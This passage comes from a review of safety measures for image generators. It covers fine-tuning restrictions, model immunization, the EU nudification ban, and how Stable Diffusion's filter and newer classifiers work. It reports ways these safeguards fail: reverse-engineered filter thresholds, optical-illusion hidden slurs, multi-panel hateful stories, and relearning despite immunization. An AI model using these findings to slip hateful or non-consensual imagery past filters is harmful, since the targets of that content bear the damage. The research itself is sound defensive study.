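Even if the original training data is cleaned, users can supply the missing pictures themselves through fine-tuning, which the proposal would restrict. Read literally, the proposal covers DreamBooth and arguably Textual Inversion, but not SDEdit, which involves no training. To prevent misuse, a service that edits a supplied picture directly would have to refuse the picture itself.

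Qu and colleagues do not explain how to enforce the restriction. The obvious first step is to check uploads by comparing each picture with known hateful memes or running a classifier on it. Matching works poorly on new variants, and the 2023 classifier missed more than half of the successful generated memes. Pepe the Frog also appears in many harmless jokes, so a service must either judge the meaning of each picture of him or refuse them all and block legitimate users.

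A company that offers fine-tuning can also inspect the whole set of training pictures and test the finished model before handing it over. This catches more than checking pictures one at a time, because a set can reveal a purpose that a single picture does not.

Sites where people share fine-tuned models face a harder task. The shared files do not contain the training pictures, and a Textual Inversion file may hold little more than the numbers that represent one word. The site would have to load each file into a model, generate sample images and check them, without necessarily knowing which prompts produce the hateful subject.

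None of these checks affects someone who runs an open model at home with private pictures. That person doesn't need to upload the pictures, train the model on a hosted service or use a sharing site until they post the finished image. The only remaining option is to build resistance to misuse into the model before its release.

In what researchers call immunization, a developer simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the training fails. An early method, IMMA, worked this way but damaged the model's harmless abilities. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this damage by alternating between two kinds of training. One makes the model worse at an unwanted subject and scrambles its internal representation of that subject, while the other preserves performance on safe pictures.

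On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GIFT resisted retraining on 26 everyday objects roughly as well as IMMA or somewhat less well, and it kept harmless images close in quality to those of the untreated model. In a test with Van Gogh's style, GIFT prevented relearning for about 600 training steps, while a model that had only had the style erased relearned it within 100. After that, the GIFT model began to produce images resembling the training examples, but it still could not apply the style freely to new subjects.

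Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, including IMMA but not GIFT. Protection weakened substantially when the user's training differed from what the developer had simulated. In many cases, the immunized model relearned the unwanted ability nearly as well as an untreated one. This weakness matters because immunization is meant for models that strangers download and train in ways the developer can't control.

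The two teams' image-generation experiments covered objects, artists' styles and, in GIFT's case, pornography, but neither team tested hateful memes. Memes could be harder to block because developers must choose which subjects to block before releasing a model, and new hateful symbols keep appearing. Immunizing future models also doesn't affect copies of older models that people already have. For now, the recommendation is practical for hosted services, but nobody has shown that it can work against a determined home user.

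### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's AI Act now restricts another kind of image editing. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes the ban, which did not come from Qu's work, to global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

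The prohibition on non-consensual images covers realistic pictures, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that it applies to selling, supplying or using a system that generates such material. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

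The ban also covers general-purpose tools. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that the provisional deal reached in May covered both systems built to create such content and systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards. A hosted editing service in Europe therefore has a legal reason to adopt controls much like those that Qu and colleagues recommend, though for different content. The ban does not cover a cartoon meme that attacks an ethnic group, because such a meme is neither realistic nor sexual.

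For open models, the law shifts some responsibility to the supplier, but it can't stop users from deleting a safeguard after they download the model. The ban is so recent that enforcement has not yet shown whether a removable filter counts as a reasonable safety measure.

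## Checking images after they are generated

Unsafe images can still appear after a developer has cleaned the training data and screened the prompt, so the last safeguard is to check the finished picture. In 2023, Qu and colleagues built a classifier that clearly beat Stable Diffusion's own filter on their test images. But in later studies they found kinds of hateful images that almost every classifier misses.

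### Stable Diffusion's filter

Stable Diffusion's developers released the filter without documenting it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how it operates. CLIP first turns the finished image into an embedding x, a list of 768 numbers. The filter contains 17 fixed embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each made from a word or phrase for an unwanted concept. It calculates the cosine similarity between the image and each concept:

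cos(x, cᵢ) = (x · cᵢ) ÷ (|x| × |cᵢ|)

x · cᵢ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two embeddings, and |x| and |cᵢ| are their lengths. Each concept has its own threshold tᵢ, between 0.18 and 0.22. If cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one concept, the user gets a black rectangle. Three more embeddings represent children. If the image is close to any of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the filter slightly stricter.

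The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them, to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by embedding thousands of candidates and looking for matches. All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity, so the filter has no concept for violence, gore or hate. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt used "Joe Biden" or "a man" instead.

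### The 2023 classifier

The classifier that Qu and colleagues built also uses CLIP, but it learns from labeled images instead of a list of words. They left CLIP unchanged and trained five small neural networks on its embeddings, one for each unsafe category in the 2023 study. Each network gives a yes or no, and the image counts as unsafe if any of them gives a yes. They trained this "multi-headed" classifier on 60% of their 800 labeled images and tested it on the rest, alongside the built-in filter and two versions of Q16.

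| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in filter | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Q16 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Q16, retrained on the team's images | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Multi-headed classifier | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Among 1,000 images with the same mix as the labeled set, 275 would be unsafe. The built-in filter would miss about 132 of these and wrongly block about 99 safe images. The multi-headed classifier would miss about 60 and wrongly block about 32.

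The test favors the new classifier, which was trained on images from the same generators and prompts as the test images. The built-in filter is also at a disadvantage because it targets sexually explicit content, and only 48 of the 220 unsafe images in the labeled set were sexually explicit. The filter still caught 52% of the unsafe test images, so it must have blocked many violent or disturbing ones by accident, perhaps because they showed bare skin.

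Retraining Q16 raised its F1 score from 0.59 to 0.80, almost level with the new classifier. Most of the new classifier's advantage over the original Q16 therefore seems to come from training on similar images, and little from having a separate network for each category. The separate networks still help moderators by indicating what kind of unsafe content an image contains.

The multi-headed classifier kept its lead over the built-in filter on newer images. In the study of multimodal generators by Leng and colleagues, it agreed with human labels on 73.5% of a sample, compared with 59.0% for the built-in filter. Both did worse than in 2023, but the gap was still about 15 percentage points. The prompts reused from the 2023 study may have helped the multi-headed classifier.

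The multi-headed classifier flagged only 19 of the 43 successful variants of hateful memes (44.19%) that the team had made with editing tools. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 60%. The labeled set contained only 35 hateful images, which would leave about 21 for training. Qu and colleagues recommend adding hateful memes to the training data of future classifiers.

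### A broader test

For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to find web images in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones on Lexica. They labeled 12,932 results by hand and discarded those that were too unclear to judge. Of the 10,146 images left, about half were AI-generated and 4,048 were unsafe. The annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.47), so small differences between classifiers' scores are hard to interpret.

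The team tested five conventional classifiers: the built-in filter, the multi-headed classifier, Q16 and two nudity detectors. They also tested the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V by asking them in writing whether each image was safe. They scored each classifier only on the categories it covers. The table gives F1 scores for two of the 11 categories.

| Classifier | Sexual, web | Sexual, AI | Sexual, all | Hate, web | Hate, AI | Hate, all |
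|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| Multi-headed classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 | 0.320 | 0.225 | 0.292 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 | – | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | – | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 | 0.227 | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.351 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
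| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.556 | 0.254 | 0.423 |

On sexual images, the built-in filter scores slightly higher than the multi-headed classifier overall (0.785 to 0.757) but lower on the AI-generated ones (0.727 to 0.815). The multi-headed classifier was trained only on AI-generated images. Both nudity detectors, trained only on real images, also did worse on AI-generated ones. The advice to train classifiers on AI-generated images too is based on these results.

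Not all of the scores support this advice. LLaVA did much better on AI-generated sexual images than on those from the web, although nobody had trained it specifically to detect unsafe AI-generated images. The multi-headed classifier did worse on AI-generated hate than on hate from the web, despite having had such training. Most of the Lexica images came from Stable Diffusion, so a classifier trained on them would need new examples to keep up with the generators of 2026.

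When the team grouped the classifiers' mistakes, painted styles and grids of several small pictures stood out as features of the AI-generated images. The team then made painted and grid versions of 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognized. Three classifiers trained only on real images generally recognized fewer of these versions as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. A test with 17 photographs can show that the effect exists, but not how often it matters in practice. In the final 2025 version of the paper, which is more cautious than the first, Qu and colleagues write that these features "might disrupt" a classifier's predictions.

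Hate was one of the hardest categories for the classifiers, but their low scores partly reflect how few of the images in it were hateful. The five classifiers that cover hate have an average F1 score of 0.35, compared with 0.76 for the seven that cover sexual images. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones, while Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that only about 16% of the images in the hate category were actually hateful. With so few hateful images, false alarms can outnumber correct flags and lower F1. On a set with equal numbers of hateful and safe images, the same error rates would give both classifiers an F1 of about 0.75.

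Even so, a platform could hardly use a classifier that wrongly blocks two in five safe images in this category. Both GPT-4V and Q16 also missed 58 hateful images, including tattooed swastikas and the Happy Merchant caricature.

### PerspectiveVision

GPT-4V had the best overall score, but checking 1,000 images with it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision as an open alternative by training LLaVA further on 80% of the *UnsafeBench* images. The user lists the banned categories in the prompt, and the model labels the image either as safe or with the banned category it falls into.

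To teach the model to follow the list, the researchers used each unsafe image in two kinds of training examples. The correct answer was "unsafe" when the list included the image's category and "safe" when it didn't, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing one answer per image.

On the remaining 20% of the *UnsafeBench* images, PerspectiveVision had an F1 score of 0.844, against 0.717 for GPT-4V. Five datasets from other sources give a fairer comparison. On these, the 2024 version of the paper reports averages of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V. This lead is too small to mean much, and the reported averages do not match the scores for the individual datasets, which average 0.815 and 0.789.

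As the paper describes them, three of the five datasets contain only unsafe images, so a program that flagged everything would score perfectly on them. The other two also test for false alarms. On these, PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and 0.675, ahead of GPT-4V's 0.532 and 0.577, but neither did well. Much stronger vision-language models have since replaced GPT-4V, so these results are weak evidence about the best option today.

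The additional training helped more clearly with small changes to an image's pixels, whether random or deliberate. PerspectiveVision still judged 91% to 95% of the altered images correctly, compared with 67% to 73% for the original LLaVA in a similar test.

### Recognizing content and judging it

A vision-language model can misjudge an image because it fails to recognize the content or fails to treat it as unsafe. In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested these abilities separately. They selected 1,567 *UnsafeBench* images showing 75 unsafe concepts, such as swastikas and assaults. They left out the political and spam categories, the most disputed part of the earlier definitions, because people often consider such content harmless.

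Eight models chose the concept in each image from four options, then judged whether the image was safe in a general setting such as social media. The small version of LLaVA chose the right concept for 93% of the images but judged the safety of only 37% correctly. Models could also judge an image differently from a description of it. For example, GPT-4o advised against posting a self-harm image when the researchers described it in words, but approved the picture itself.

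Qu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve the judgments. The model answered questions about images, a second program scored whether each answer was correct, and the training favored high-scoring answers while penalizing large changes to the model's original behavior. This worked better than two standard training methods and preserved the model's general abilities. The models already recognized most of the content, so this training could correct many moderation errors without teaching them to recognize new things.

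### Hidden messages

Optical illusions cause the opposite problem, because the models do not detect the hateful content. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu and colleagues generated 1,860 innocent-looking scenes, each meant to hide one of 62 hateful slurs or symbols. Annotators found the intended message in 1,571 of them. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 scenes, and in the other 540 only under special conditions, such as viewing a blurred or smaller version.

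Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blocked only 3.0% of the 1,860 images. The best of six classifiers, Q16, detected 20.9% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols, compared with 69.6% and 84.6% when the same messages appeared openly. The best results from nine vision-language models were 10.2% for hidden slurs and 9.0% for hidden symbols. GPT-4o flagged every openly displayed message but only about 3% of the hidden ones. The researchers traced the problem to image encoders such as CLIP, which capture the details of the visible scene but little of the larger pattern. A lack of knowledge about hate symbols was not the cause, because the models were almost as bad at naming hidden digits, and the best identified fewer than one in ten.

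Blurring the images and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These figures cover only hateful images, so they do not show how many harmless images the same treatment would cause the models to flag.

The team also retrained CLIP using a collection of about 3,000 illusions, half hateful and half harmless. The best version classified 93.8% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 62% to 64% for versions that left CLIP itself unchanged. The same hidden messages probably appeared in both the training and test images, so the classifier might do worse on new symbols. Every test image was an illusion, but a platform would also need the classifier to handle ordinary pictures.

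### Stories told through several images

Checking images one at a time also fails when no single image contains the hateful message. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Nazi children's book. One picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer, and the next shows the couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich. Qu is the third of the paper's six authors.

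The researchers adapted 55 hateful stories into sequences of two to five ordinary-looking pictures. They made 4,950 attempts to generate these sequences with five image generators from Google and OpenAI. Depending on the generator, between 80.4% and 99.0% of the completed sequences conveyed the hateful meaning. The two generators with the lowest rates often garbled the Chinese text that some stories depended on, so their lower rates did not reflect better safeguards.

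The team then tested detectors on 969 hateful sequences and 990 harmless ones with similar characters and settings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model, did best when given all the pictures in a sequence together. It detected 67.5% of the hateful sequences and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. LlavaGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, detected none of the hateful sequences.

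A service that runs the generator can do better because it also has the prompts. Leng and colleagues used the same Gemini model to build a monitor that checks all the prompts so far before each new picture. In a test with 110 hateful and 110 harmless stories, it caught 97.3% of the hateful ones and wrongly stopped 1.8% of the harmless ones. When the user had supplied the first picture, the monitor caught 92.6% with no false alarms. A social media platform usually has only the finished pictures. The best method there detected 80.2% by having a model describe the pictures and then judge the description.

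### Newer classifiers and what they miss

Developers of newer classifiers have used *UnsafeBench* mainly as a test. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces one such classifier, uses it as one of three multi-category test sets. The developers of ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, reported an F1 score of 64.2% on UnsafeBench's sexual category. *KidsNanny* (2026), a study of child-safety filters, measured 76.7% for the same classifier and suggests that differences in thresholds, prompts or test images explain the gap. A gap this large for one classifier is a good reason to ignore small leads on this benchmark. Both scores are below the 78.5% of Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter, although the test images may have differed.

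Some of the influence ran the other way, since Qu and colleagues drew on LlavaGuard's categories when they narrowed their own list in 2025.

An image can also be harmful because of what people can do with it. *FVH-Bench* tests generators with requests for such images, including diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow and forged records that support a false claim. The 11 generators refused only 2.45% of these requests on average. The researchers then ran safety classifiers on 500 of the harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same types. The table shows the share of harmful examples that each classifier detected from images alone, both for these images and for hateful stories.

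| Classifier | Hateful stories | Images with harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.4% | 14.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | – | 5.6% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 7.3% | – |
| ImageGuard | – | 20.4% |
| Q16 | 34.9% | – |
| Shieldstral | – | 44.0% |
| Best general model | 67.5% | 62.6% |
| Best method proposed in the study | 80.2% | 90.8% |

ShieldGemma 2 also flagged 5.5% of the harmless images in *FVH-Bench*, so its verdicts barely distinguished harmful images from harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 improved from 14.6% to 43.0% when it received the prompt as well as the image, which is another advantage for the company that runs the generator, since it has the prompt.

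The best method in the study used GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, to answer separate questions about whether the image contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the visual presentation supported that harm, and whether the context made the image harmless. It detected 90.8% of the harmful images with no false alarms. The same researchers defined the harms and designed the questions, so the method may do worse on harms that others define.

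The dedicated classifiers are mostly intended to detect sexual, violent or hateful content that is visible in a single image, and their low scores do not mean that they fail at that task. Adding categories to their policies may not be enough to cover these other harms. *UnsafeBench* already lists deception and illegal activity, but a forged record can look exactly like a genuine one, and a classifier that receives only the image may be unable to tell them apart.
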